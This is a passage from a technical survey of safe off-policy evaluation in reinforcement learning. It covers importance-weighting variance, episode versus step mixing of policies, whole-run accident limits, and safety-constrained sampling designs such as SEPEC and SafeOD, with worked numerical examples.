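As β shrinks, the variance grows without bound. At exactly zero, the variance disappears and the bias of 1 returns.

The last column of the table, the important one for safety, shows that making the dangerous action rarer doesn't reduce the number of dangerous actions needed for a given accuracy. It only spreads them over a longer period. Spreading them out may still be very useful to an operator who can repair one server at a time but not ten, or who wants to stop after the first sign of trouble. But an average limit constrains only the rate of harm, not the total.

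Mixing the target policy with a safer baseline can even increase total harm. Suppose the evaluator wants 1,000 episodes of a target policy that causes 0.05 units of harm per episode. Running it alone causes 50 units. If the target runs in only 10% of episodes, the evaluator also has to run 9,000 episodes of the baseline, which causes 0.01 units per episode, and the total rises to 140. But if the baseline would have run anyway, both plans add 40 units, because each target episode replaces a baseline episode that causes 0.04 units less.

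More generally, the second moment under a mixture is never more than 1/λ times what it would be under the target. The evaluator weights each squared reward by the square of the importance weight. One factor of the weight converts the average back into the target's average, and the other is at most 1/λ:

$$\mathbb E_b\left[w^2R^2\right]=\mathbb E_\pi\left[wR^2\right]\le\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\left[R^2\right]$$

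In the example, a share of 0.1 gives a ceiling of 1,010, and the actual figure of 1,001 nearly reaches it.

Part of this price comes from the estimator and not from the problem itself. Li and colleagues prove that in a simple bandit the mean squared error of importance weighting is exactly (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/*n*. The term *V*₁ comes from noise in the rewards, and *V*₂ from the chance variation in which actions come up:

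$$V_1=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),\qquad V_2=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)}\,r(a)^2-V(\pi)^2$$

where σ²(*a*) is the variance of the reward for action *a*. Their lower bound for all estimators contains *V*₁ but not *V*₂. The rewards in the two-action example have no noise, so *V*₁ is zero and the entire 1,001 is *V*₂.

An evaluator can avoid *V*₂ with the slightly biased estimator described earlier, which averages each action's rewards separately. With 10,000 decisions and β = 0.001, this estimator is exactly right unless the dangerous action is missing, which happens in about 1 dataset in 22,000. Its mean squared error is about 0.000045, compared with 0.1 for importance weighting. In Li and colleagues' simulations with ten actions, the separate averages did badly in small samples because of their bias, but quickly approached the lower bound as the samples grew, which importance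 weighting never did.

When rewards are noisy, every estimator needs data from dangerous decisions. If the dangerous action's reward has a standard deviation of 50 around its average of −100, then *V*₁ = 0.25/β. Li and colleagues show that in large samples no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below *V*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of decisions. To reach an error of 0.01, the best estimator therefore needs about 25/β decisions. About 25 of these are dangerous, which is fewer than 100 but does not depend on β.

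Separate averages are harder to use when there are many contexts. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) derives a lower bound for this setting that importance weighting does match under suitable conditions. The estimator that Kallus and colleagues recommend predicts each action's reward with a model and applies importance weights only to the prediction errors. If the evaluator knows the behavior probabilities and fits the model on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. With an accurate model, the estimator reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, but that variance still includes reward noise multiplied by the squared weights.

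### Mixing by episode or by step

With sequences, the designer can draw once per episode or at every step, and these two designs have very different variances.

Under episode mixing, the probability of a whole history is λ times its probability under the target plus 1 − λ times its probability under the baseline. The environment's transition probabilities cancel as before, and the weight of an episode is

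$$w=\frac{\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\lambda\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+(1-\lambda)\prod_t b_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\le\frac1\lambda$$

The ceiling does not depend on episode length. The same ceiling applies to the per-decision estimator, which takes the products only up to the step of each reward.

Under step mixing, each step has its own ratio of up to 1/λ, and the ratios multiply, so after *T* steps the weight can reach (1/λ)^*T*. With a share of λ = 0.1, ten steps and a baseline that never agrees with the target, episode mixing produces a full target episode with probability 0.1. Step mixing produces one only if it picks the target at all ten steps, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰. In 1,000 episodes, the evaluator would expect about 100 full target episodes from episode mixing, but would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of seeing even one from step mixing.

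The problem remains when the policies overlap at every step. Suppose the target picks each of two actions half the time and the baseline picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of state. If each step follows the target with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise, the actions have probabilities 0.86 and 0.14. The second moment of a one-step weight is then 0.25/0.86 + 0.25/0.14, or about 2.08. The second moment of the full weight grows to about 1,490 over ten steps and 2.2 million over twenty. With episode mixing, it can't exceed 10, however long the episode is.

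*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance of whole-episode weighting grows at least exponentially with episode length, under conditions on how the system mixes over time and on the size of the one-step ratios. Researchers call this growth the curse of horizon. The paper also proves that as an episode gets longer, its weighted return almost surely tends to zero, even though the average weighted return equals the target policy's true value. Almost every long episode therefore contributes almost nothing, and a few extremely rare ones make up nearly all of the average.

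Per-decision weights don't generally solve this problem. The variance still grows exponentially if rewards keep coming at a steady rate and later rewards count nearly as much as early ones. In a two-step example from the same paper, the per-decision estimator has about twice the variance of the whole-episode estimator (0.245 against 0.12).

Episode mixing is consistent with these theorems because they concern behavior policies that choose actions based only on the current state, whereas under episode mixing the choice also depends on the draw made at the start. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode's total reward is at most *T*, so with whole-episode weights the second moment of the weighted total is at most *T*²/λ. The variance therefore grows at most with the square of the episode length, not exponentially.

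Some estimators reduce the variance under step mixing by using less of the history. They replace the product of ratios with a comparison of how often the two policies visit each state and action. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance then grows no faster than *T*² if those visit ratios are bounded and the evaluator knows them exactly. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the ratios, which often introduces bias.

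No estimator helps if an important state can be reached only by following the target policy at every step. An example is a lock that opens after ten correct digits. A million episodes of step mixing would almost certainly never open it, so an evaluator with no other knowledge could not tell what was behind it. Li and colleagues extend their lower bound to sequences by treating each whole history as one action.

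Evaluators also need to use weights that match how the data were collected. For example, episode mixing might run the target policy for a tenth of episodes and a baseline that never agrees with it for the rest. If an evaluator computed the weights as if the policy had been drawn separately at each step, every ten-step target episode would get a weight of 10¹⁰, and the estimate would average a billion times the true value.

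Step mixing has a separate safety problem, because its cost isn't a weighted average of the two policies' costs. For example, suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle in two moves. The baseline policy moves left twice and the target policy moves right twice. Both routes are safe, but moving once in each direction hits the obstacle. Episode mixing never causes a collision, while step mixing with a share of 0.1 causes a collision in 18% of episodes (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The share formula therefore applies only to episode mixing, which draws the policy once per episode.

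Some safety limits rule out episode mixing. Suppose all of the target's expected cost of 0.05 comes from an overheated state that it reaches in one episode out of ten, where the expected further cost is 0.5. If the target runs in 10% of episodes, the mixture reaches that state in only 1% of them, so its overall average cost is low. But the baseline never reaches that state, so whenever the system is there, the target is in control and the expected further cost is 0.5, however small the target's share of episodes. The mixture would therefore violate a rule that expected further cost must stay below 0.1 from every state.

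Mixing at each step could satisfy this rule. If the baseline's expected further cost from the overheated state is 0.01 and the state requires only one decision, giving the target a share of 0.1 brings the average there to 0.059. Limits that hold in every state can therefore leave room for an unbiased estimate, but if the permitted share is small at many steps, the variance may be too high for the estimate to be useful. Chen and colleagues impose a limit of this kind for sequences, measured against the target's own expected further cost. Their limit always leaves room because the target satisfies it, and they prove that it implies the average limit over the whole episode.

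### Limits on the whole run

Safety limits that apply on average cap the rate of dangerous actions, while a limit on the chance of any accident during the entire data collection effectively caps the total number of such actions, and the estimate then stops improving.

Let the dangerous action in the two-action example always cause an accident, and suppose the operator allows a 1% chance of any accident. Data collection continues after an accident if one happens. With *N* decisions, the largest permitted β satisfies

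$$(1-\beta)^N=0.99,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\approx\frac{0.01005}{N}$$

For 1,000 decisions, that is about one in 100,000. The importance weight of the dangerous action is 0.01/β, or about 0.995*N*. A single accident therefore changes the average of *N* weighted rewards by

$$\frac{0.995N\times(-100)}{N}=-99.5$$

The length of the run cancels out of the calculation. In 99% of runs, no accident occurs and the estimate is about 0.99. Nearly all the other runs have exactly one accident and give an estimate of about −98.5, while two accidents give about −198. The runs with accidents average −99.01, so the overall average is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × (−99.01) = −0.01. This equals the target policy's value, although no single run gives an estimate close to it.

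Collecting more data doesn't reduce the variance of the estimate if the allowed risk for the whole run stays fixed. The variance is roughly 1/(*N*β), and *N*β stays at 0.01005, so the variance is about 99.5 whether the run has a thousand decisions or a billion. Under an average limit, β would stay the same as *N* grew, and the variance would fall in proportion to 1/*N*.

A cleverer estimator or sampling scheme can't rescue the result. Return to the two environments in which the dangerous action has a reward of −100 or 0, and suppose it counts as an accident in both. Runs without an accident look the same in each environment. Let *e* be the average error of the estimate in those runs, which make up at least 99% of the total. For the errors to cancel, the remaining runs must have an average error of at least 99 times *e* in the opposite direction. The mean squared error is then at least

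$$0.99\,e^2+0.01\,(99e)^2=99\,e^2$$

As before, *e* must have an absolute value of at least 0.5 in one of the two environments, so every unbiased estimator has a mean squared error of at least 24.75 in at least one of them. Always answering 0.49, without collecting any data, would give a mean squared error of 0.25 in both. Unbiased estimation is possible here, but its worst-case error is about a hundred times that of the fixed guess.

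Biased estimators can't do much better than the guess. The chance that the dangerous action never appears stays at 99% however long the run is, so Li and colleagues' lower bound stays at about 0.25.

The baseline's own accidents also count toward the limit. If it has an accident once in 100,000 decisions, it uses up a 1% allowance in about 1,000 decisions, leaving no room for the target policy. In a longer run, the baseline alone breaks the limit, even though everyone accepts it as safe.

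People sometimes use similar language for a much weaker guarantee. The training guarantee of Mestres and colleagues limits each policy's chance of an accident per episode, so accidents can still happen. Their bound on the chance that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of policy updates. Keeping that bound at 1% over 1,000 updates means allowing a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure at each update. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 roughly doubles the number of trial runs per update at most, because that number grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance shrinks. There is no similarly easy way to guarantee that no accident will happen.

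A whole-run limit is less restrictive when a dangerous action rarely causes an accident. If one in 10,000 dangerous actions causes an accident, a 1% limit permits about 100 such actions per run. This is enough to measure a loss that occurs every time, such as extra wear on a cooling fan. But if the average of −100 comes from a loss of 1,000,000 in each accident, 99% of runs will still contain no sign of that loss.

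## Designing safe sampling for one-step decisions

A mixture of the target and a baseline can satisfy most average limits, but the evaluator can adjust only the target's share. In a one-step problem, the evaluator can set the probability of each action separately. The probabilities that give the most accurate estimate depend on the size of each action's rewards. Sampling with them is sometimes also safer than running the target, but in the two-action example it is far more dangerous.

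### The most accurate sampling policy

Take a single context, and let *m*(*a*) be the average squared reward of action *a*, which equals *r*(*a*)² + σ²(*a*). The second moment of an importance-weighted reward is

$$S(b)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)}\,m(a)$$

and its variance is *S*(*b*) − *V*(π)². The target's value does not depend on the behavior policy, so the evaluator only has to minimize *S*(*b*).

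Giving an action slightly more probability reduces its term at the rate π(*a*)²*m*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)². If the rate were higher for one action than for another, moving some probability to the first would reduce the total. At the minimum the rates are therefore equal, which means

$$b^*(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\sqrt{m(a')}},\qquad S(b^*)=\Bigl(\sum_a\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}\Bigr)^2$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other policy does better:

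$$\Bigl(\sum_a\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}\Bigr)^2=\Bigl(\sum_a\sqrt{b(a)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sqrt{b(a)}}\Bigr)^2\le\sum_a b(a)\cdot S(b)=S(b)$$

The evaluator should sample an action often if the target policy takes it often or if its rewards are large, whether positive or negative. Weighted rewards then have the same typical size for every action, so no single action dominates the error.

Wan and colleagues print this formula without the square root. Without it, actions are sampled in proportion to π(*a*)*m*(*a*), which gives a second moment of Σπ(*a*)*m*(*a*). Running the target policy gives the same second moment, so this sampling has no benefit.

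When there are several contexts, the evaluator applies the formula within each one. The contexts arrive at random, which adds variance that no behavior policy can reduce.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

In many recommendation problems, the reward is 1 if the user plays the item and 0 otherwise. The squared reward then equals the reward, so *m*(*a*) is the success rate μ(*a*), and the best sampling probabilities are proportional to π(*a*)√μ(*a*). Douglas and colleagues proved this in May 2026, along with the result that this sampling policy earns at least as much reward as the target policy while it collects the data.

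In one of their examples, the target policy recommends item 1 with probability 0.1 and item 2 with probability 0.9, but users play item 1 in 90% of cases and item 2 in only 10%. Multiplying each target probability by the square root of the play rate gives 0.1 × √0.9 ≈ 0.095 and 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.285, a ratio of one to three, so the best sampling probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The average reward rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and the variance per decision falls from 0.148 to 0.112, so the evaluator needs 24% fewer decisions for the same accuracy. If harm means lost reward, this design is both safer and more accurate than on-policy evaluation.

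The proof is short. Draw an action from the target and let *Y* be the square root of its success rate. The target earns 𝔼[*Y*²] on average, and the optimal sampling policy earns 𝔼[*Y*³]/𝔼[*Y*]. The difference is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[Y^3]}{\mathbb E[Y]}-\mathbb E[Y^2]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Y^2)}{\mathbb E[Y]}\ge 0$$

because *Y*² rises whenever *Y* does.

A deterministic target offers no such gain, since the formula returns the target itself. To minimize the worst-case variance, an evaluator who knows nothing about the success rates should also run the target. Suppose every action has the same success rate *t*. The variance per decision is then *t*Σπ(*a*)²/*b*(*a*) − *t*². The sum is 1 if *b* equals π and more than 1 otherwise, so every other policy has a higher worst-case variance than the target's 1/4.

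In practice, evaluators usually have only estimates of the success rates, and errors in them can make the design less accurate than running the target. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each estimate toward the average for its context, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation among the estimates is noise. If half of the variance is noise, each estimate moves halfway to the average. If the estimates move all the way, they become equal and the design is the same as the target. In simulations with 1,000 contexts, 1,000 actions and 50,000 decisions, this adjusted design was more accurate than running the target and earned more reward across the noise levels tested.

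Wrong estimates make the design less efficient, but they bias importance weighting only when an estimate of exactly zero removes an action from the data. For example, an item that users play 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting no plays in 20 trials. A designer who used the observed rate of zero would never recommend the item, and the evaluation would leave out its contribution. Pulling the estimate toward a positive average also prevents this.

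### When the most accurate design is dangerous

When rewards are 0 or 1, an action with a higher average squared reward also has a higher average reward. Douglas and colleagues leave other rewards to future work, and their result about earnings does not hold for all nonnegative rewards. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while a second gives 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. A target policy that picks each action half the time earns 0.75 on average. The second action's average squared reward is 5, compared with 1 for the first, so the best sampling policy picks the second action 69% of the time and earns 0.65 on average.

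Large negative rewards make the conflict much worse. In the two-action example, π(*a*)√*m*(*a*) is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the ordinary action and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the dangerous one. The most accurate policy therefore takes the dangerous action 50.3% of the time, about 50 times as often as the target policy does.

| | Running the target | Most accurate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per decision | 101 | 3.96 |
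| Decisions for a standard deviation of 0.1 | 10,100 | 396 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 101 | 199 |
| Expected total reward | −101 | −19,700 |

The design minimizes the number of decisions rather than the harm they cause. It reaches the same accuracy with a twenty-fifth of the decisions, but it takes about twice as many dangerous actions and gives up nearly all the ordinary rewards that would have offset the harm.

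Some designs estimate the size of the noise while they collect data. *SPEED* (Mukherjee, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does this for actions whose average reward is a linear function of known features. Its error exceeds that of a design given the noise levels in advance, and this excess shrinks roughly as *n*^(−3/2), where *n* is the number of decisions. Simply running the target policy gives an excess that shrinks only as 1/*n*. But SPEED has no safety limit, so a harmful action with noisy rewards could receive a large share of the samples.

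### SEPEC: adding a safety limit

SEPEC, the framework of Wan and colleagues, chooses the most accurate policy among those that satisfy a safety limit. It estimates how much better or worse the target π₁ is than the baseline π₀. Writing Δ(*a*) for π₁(*a*) − π₀(*a*), the estimator weights each reward by Δ(*a*)/*b*(*a*), and its variance over *T* decisions is

$$\frac1T\left[\sum_a\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{b(a)}\bigl(r(a)^2+\sigma^2(a)\bigr)-\bigl(V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)\bigr)^2\right]$$

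Because the rewards and noise levels are unknown before any data arrive, Wan and colleagues replace them with a common upper bound and minimize ΣΔ(*a*)²/*b*(*a*). Without a safety limit, the solution is to sample each action in proportion to |Δ(*a*)|, the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it.

Minimizing the simplified objective also minimizes the worst-case variance if average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a known maximum. The variance is greatest when every action has an average reward of 1 and the maximum noise. The two policies then have the same value, so the subtracted term is zero and the variance is proportional to the simplified objective.

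The safety limit requires the behavior policy to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the baseline's expected reward, whatever the true rewards between 0 and 1 turn out to be. This is equivalent to a minimum probability for each action:

$$b(a)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

The minimum is necessary because the limit can fail if any action's probability falls below it. If that action has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the behavior policy earns *b*(*a*), which is less than the required (1 − ε)π₀(*a*). The minimum is also sufficient, because multiplying each inequality by the action's reward, which is never negative, and adding them up gives the limit. With several contexts, the same minimum applies in each one, because the rewards might be zero in all the others.

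A policy that meets these minimums can assign the remaining fraction ε of its probability freely. It therefore has the form (1 − ε)π₀ + ε*q*, where *q* can be any policy. A plain mixture uses the target policy as *q*, while SEPEC searches for the best *q*.

SEPEC also includes the support condition as a constraint, which requires the behavior policy to give positive probability to every action on which the two policies differ. Wan and colleagues write this only for actions that the target takes more often than the baseline, but the minimums guarantee it for the rest. Any action that the baseline takes more often than the target has a positive baseline probability, and therefore a positive minimum. The resulting problem is convex, meaning that any locally optimal solution is also globally optimal, and standard software solves it quickly.

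### A worked comparison

Wan and colleagues illustrate the objective with a baseline policy that has action probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and a target policy that has (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both policies choose action 3 with probability 0.5, so its reward doesn't affect the difference between their values. Sampling action 3 therefore doesn't help estimate that difference, though the safety limit may require it.

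With ε = 0.2, the minimum probabilities are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40, which leaves 0.20 to assign. The objective is 0.09/*b*(1) + 0.09/*b*(2), so adding probability to the less likely of the first two actions reduces the objective most. Action 2 is still less likely than action 1 after receiving all 0.20, so SEPEC's solution is (0.32, 0.28, 0.40).

| Design | Action probabilities | Objective | Meets the limit? |
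|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.13 | No |
| Mixture, 20% target | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Half target, half baseline | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| SEPEC | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.54 | No |
| Best without a limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 | No |

In the worst case, the mixture needs 37% more decisions than SEPEC for the same accuracy. The half-and-half design, a standard A/B test, is less accurate than SEPEC and also breaks the safety limit. Staying within the limit still takes more data, since the best design without a limit needs 40% fewer decisions than SEPEC.

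That last design shows that comparing two policies requires less data than evaluating either one. It never takes action 3, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the difference but not of the target's value, half of which may come from action 3. SEPEC's minimums prevent this problem because they keep every baseline action in the data. To estimate the target's value alone, the evaluator replaces Δ(*a*) with π₁(*a*) in the objective and keeps the same safety limit.

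### How existing data relax the limit

The requirement to be safe for every possible reward function is very cautious. Existing data usually rule out many of those functions, and SEPEC can use such data to build a confidence region, a set of reward functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version gives each action its own interval and divides the allowed error δ equally among the actions. The limit then has to hold only for reward functions in the region:

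$$\sum_a r(a)\,\bigl[b(a)-(1-\varepsilon)\pi_0(a)\bigr]\ge0\quad\text{for every } r \text{ in the region}$$

An action's sampling probability can now fall below its old minimum if other actions make up for the lost reward. The safety guarantee is slightly weaker because it fails if the true rewards lie outside the region.

The region contains infinitely many reward functions, each with its own constraint. Wan and colleagues handle this with a cutting-plane method, which adds constraints one at a time. It finds the best policy under the constraints so far, then searches the region for the reward function under which this policy does worst. If the policy satisfies the constraint even there, the method stops. Otherwise it adds that function's constraint and solves the problem again.

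Suppose existing data put every action's average reward in the three-action example between 0.3 and 0.6. The first policy, chosen without constraints, is (0.5, 0.5, 0). It exceeds the old minimums by 0.18 and 0.42 on the first two actions and falls short by 0.40 on the third. In the worst case, the first two actions have average rewards of 0.3 and the third has 0.6. The sum is then 0.60 × 0.3 − 0.40 × 0.6 = −0.06, so the policy fails. With the constraint for this worst case added, the best policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Its worst-case sum is zero, so the method stops after two rounds. The objective is 0.45, a quarter lower than SEPEC's 0.60 without the data.

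Using old data to choose the policy does not bias the new estimate, because the new decisions still come from a fixed policy with known probabilities.

### Experiments with SEPEC

In their main bandit simulation, Wan and colleagues used ten actions with average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each run had 100 existing observations and 500 new decisions. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, several times the range of average rewards. The target was better than the baseline in about half of the 2,000 runs. They measured the error of the estimated difference, the power of a 5% test to detect a better target, and any shortfall below the minimum permitted reward.

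SEPEC had lower error and higher power than both the plain mixture and SafeOD, and its safety shortfalls were negligible. An A/B test and uniform sampling were slightly more accurate when the permitted loss was very small, but both often earned too little. A version with 30 contexts gave similar results.

The team also turned the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into a decision problem. Each context was an image, each action was a guess at the digit, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The two policies were a decision tree and a logistic regression, each trained on 1,000 images. With 1,000 decisions per run, the results largely matched those from the simulations.

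The main simulation is a weak test of safety, however. Its confidence region combined the existing data with a prior belief about each action's reward, centered on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a noise standard deviation of 3 and an average of ten observations per action, the data supplied only about 4% of the information and the prior supplied the rest. The region was therefore almost certain to contain the true rewards. An evaluator whose prior beliefs are wrong would not have this protection.

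### SafeOD: data for policies not yet chosen

SEPEC requires developers to specify the target policy before they collect data. With SafeOD, Zhu and Kveton's design, developers can collect data for evaluating any policy, including ones they have not yet written. SafeOD maximizes the smallest action probability, which minimizes the largest importance weight that any future target policy could produce.

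SafeOD uses the same safety limit as SEPEC, with α in place of 1 − ε. It first gives each action a fraction α of its baseline probability, then uses the remaining probability to raise the least likely actions to a common level. With a baseline of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and α = 0.8, the minimums are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. The remaining 0.20 raises action 1 to 0.24, then actions 1 and 2 together to 0.26. Mixing the baseline with uniform exploration raises the smallest probability to only 0.205, even with the most exploration the limit allows.

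On SEPEC's three-action example, SafeOD chooses the same sampling probabilities as SEPEC. The two designs differ if the target and baseline give a rare action the same probability. With SafeOD's baseline of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and a target of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), SEPEC keeps action 1 at its minimum probability and samples with (0.08, 0.44, 0.48), for an objective of 0.39. SafeOD samples with (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), for an objective of 0.53, so it needs 36% more decisions for this comparison. But if a developer later proposes a policy that always takes action 1, the importance weight on that action is 3.8 in SafeOD's data and 12.5 in SEPEC's.

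Zhu and Kveton also bound the error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *n* decisions, the estimate for any one fixed policy is off by at most

$$\frac{1}{\min_a b(a)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the example above, 10,000 decisions give a bound of 0.052 at 95% confidence. Extending this to every policy at once costs little when there is only one context. The estimate for any policy is a weighted average of the estimates for the three policies that always take a single action, so it is enough to bound those three errors, and the bound rises only to 0.06. With many contexts the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially, and the error bound that Zhu and Kveton prove for all policies grows with the square root of the number of contexts.

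Existing data also relax SafeOD's limit, and how much depends on how good the baseline is. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline takes two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 0.9. If the average rewards estimated from the data are about 1 and 2, the baseline already favors the better action, and SafeOD can shift the probabilities only to 0.33 and 0.67. If the estimates are reversed, the baseline favors the worse action, and SafeOD can sample both equally.

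Douglas and colleagues cover the cases between one known target and all possible targets, but without a safety limit. If the evaluator has a list of candidate targets, the sampling formula replaces the single target's probability of each action with the root mean square of the candidates' probabilities. Suppose one of ten equally likely candidates always takes an action and the other nine never do. The action's average probability is 0.1, but the root mean square is 0.32, so the action gets much more weight than it would with a simple average.

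If the target is completely unknown but the success rates are known, the best worst-case design samples each action with probability μ/(*c* + μ²), where μ is the action's success rate and *c* is a constant chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Compared with uniform sampling, this design lowers the worst-case variance from 0.99 to 0.39 and raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.7, so here too the more accurate design is also safer.

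An operator may approve only policies already in service. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, study how many observations to buy from each existing policy when their prices differ. Their method repeatedly buys from the policy that gives the greatest reduction per unit of cost in the largest variance among several targets. If each price were replaced by the policy's known expected harm per decision, the budget would cap the total expected harm.

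### Unsafe baselines and negative rewards

When there is no existing data, SEPEC and SafeOD both require the behavior policy to keep most of each action's baseline probability, including for harmful actions. If an old controller makes a damaging choice 10% of the time and ε is 0.05, the behavior policy has to make that choice at least 9.5% of the time, even if the target policy was designed to avoid it.

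Negative rewards cause a different failure, because the proof that the minimum probabilities guarantee the limit assumes that rewards are never negative. Under that assumption, an unfamiliar action can at worst earn nothing, so the fraction ε of probability that the designer can assign freely reduces the reward by at most a fraction ε of the baseline's.

That assumption is false in the two-action example. Suppose the baseline always takes the ordinary action and ε = 0.05. The two policies' probabilities differ by the same amount on both actions, so SEPEC would sample the actions equally if it had no safety constraint. The constraint requires a probability of at least 0.95 on the ordinary action, so SEPEC samples with probabilities (0.95, 0.05). It therefore takes the dangerous action five times as often as the target does. The average reward is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, while the limit was supposed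 to guarantee 0.95. Estimating only the target's value also violates the limit, because the simplified objective then selects the target itself, which has an average reward of −0.01.

Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 makes the proof valid again, but SEPEC's design then satisfies the safety constraint, as random exploration did, while losing 5.05 per decision in the original units. The tolerance is now 5% of the distance between the baseline and the worst possible outcome, which allows large losses when that outcome is disastrous.

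Applying the percentage directly to negative values can make the limit impossible to meet. If the baseline is worth −10 and the behavior policy must be worth at least 95% of that, the minimum is −9.5, and the baseline itself fails. If each action's reward could be anything between −1 and 1, no policy could satisfy the limit for every reward function.

Zhu and Kveton mention an alternative that avoids these problems, which is to let the expected reward fall at most a fixed amount below the baseline's. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect this limit. If rewards span a range of width *W*, the largest possible loss is

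$$\max_r\,\bigl[V(\pi_0)-V(b)\bigr]=W\sum_a\max\bigl(0,\ \pi_0(a)-b(a)\bigr)$$

The sum is the total amount of probability the design moves away from the baseline's choices. If the permitted loss per decision is *M*, the evaluator can therefore move at most *M*/*W* of probability.

In the two-action example, the range is 101, so a permitted loss of 0.05 allows the dangerous action in about 0.05% of decisions. The estimate of the target policy's value is still unbiased, but its variance per decision is about 2,020, twenty times the variance from running the target policy itself.

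## Designing safe sampling for sequences of decisions

In a one-step problem, changing an action's probability affects only that action's weight and the harm it does. In a sequence, it also affects which states come up later. Researchers first developed formulas for choosing behavior policies that give accurate estimates in sequences. Several years later, Chen and colleagues built on these formulas and added a limit on harm in their safe design, SCOPE.

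### Behavior policies chosen only for accuracy

Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, started from an ideal case in which nothing in the environment is random and every episode has a positive total reward. Write *g*(*h*) for the total reward of an episode *h*. There is then a behavior policy under which each episode has the probability

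$$P_b(h)=\frac{g(h)}{V(\pi)}\,P_\pi(h)$$

The importance weight of the episode is *V*(π)/*g*(*h*). Multiplying it by the total reward *g*(*h*) always gives *V*(π), so a single episode gives the exact value. However, the formula for the weight includes *V*(π), which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

Their algorithm therefore starts with the target policy and adjusts it as data arrive. After each batch, it raises the probability of each episode's actions according to the square of the episode's weighted total reward. As an episode becomes more likely, its weight falls, which keeps the adjustments from growing uncontrollably. The algorithm was tested on a small gridworld, a standard test problem in which an agent moves between squares. For a half-trained target policy, 100 episodes from the final behavior policy gave a mean squared error 85% below that of 100 on-policy episodes.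 The reduction was 31% for a fully trained target, whose total rewards varied much less.

Hanna and colleagues also added an action that ended the episode with a reward of 50, and varied how often the target policy took it. The algorithm helped most when the target policy rarely took this action, because the algorithm made the rare event common. Squaring removes the sign, so the same algorithm would make a rare reward of −50 more common too.

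Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a plain average instead of importance weights. Their method tracks how often each action has been taken and favors actions that have been taken less often than they would be under the target policy. If the target policy takes one action 20% of the time and another 80%, sampling randomly from it on five visits to a state might produce two of the first and three of the second. The method steers toward one and four. In four test problems, it had a lower mean squared error than both on-policy sampling and the algorithm of Hanna and colleagues, though the advantage shrinks when most of the noise comes from the environment.

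In the long run this method takes dangerous actions about as often as the target does, but it can take them sooner. The theory of Zhong and colleagues assumes a very large step size, with which the method always picks the action whose frequency in the data is furthest below its probability under the target. In the two-action example, the first decision is almost certainly the ordinary action. The dangerous action then makes up 0% of the data instead of 1%, so the method takes it on the second decision. After 100 decisions, the data contain one dangerous action and the average is exactly −0.01. After only two decisions, the estimate is badly biased because the average is always −49.5.

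Liu and Zhang replaced the search with a formula in 2024. Liu and colleagues explain in the extended version of that work that the one-step rule from the previous section carries over if we replace the squared reward with *m*(*s*, *a*), the expected square of the total reward the target policy would earn from that action onward. The behavior policy then samples actions in proportion to π(*a*|*s*)√*m*(*s*, *a*). Standard methods can learn *m* from old data without a model of the environment, because *m* has the same form as an ordinary value function with the reward *r* replaced by 2*rq* − *r*², where *q* is the target policy's expected return from the action.

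They also derive exactly how much the method reduces variance compared with running the target policy. In each state, this reduction is the variance of √*m* across the target policy's actions, plus a weighted sum of the reductions at later steps. The first term is large when the target policy has a rare action with very large consequences, as in the two-action example. Neither this method nor the two before it limits cost.

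### Replacing one limit with a limit in every state

Chen and colleagues start with the natural problem for a whole episode. Let *C*(*b*) be the expected total cost of a policy *b*. Among the behavior policies that give an unbiased estimate, the evaluator looks for the one with the lowest variance that satisfies

$$C(b)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C(\pi)$$

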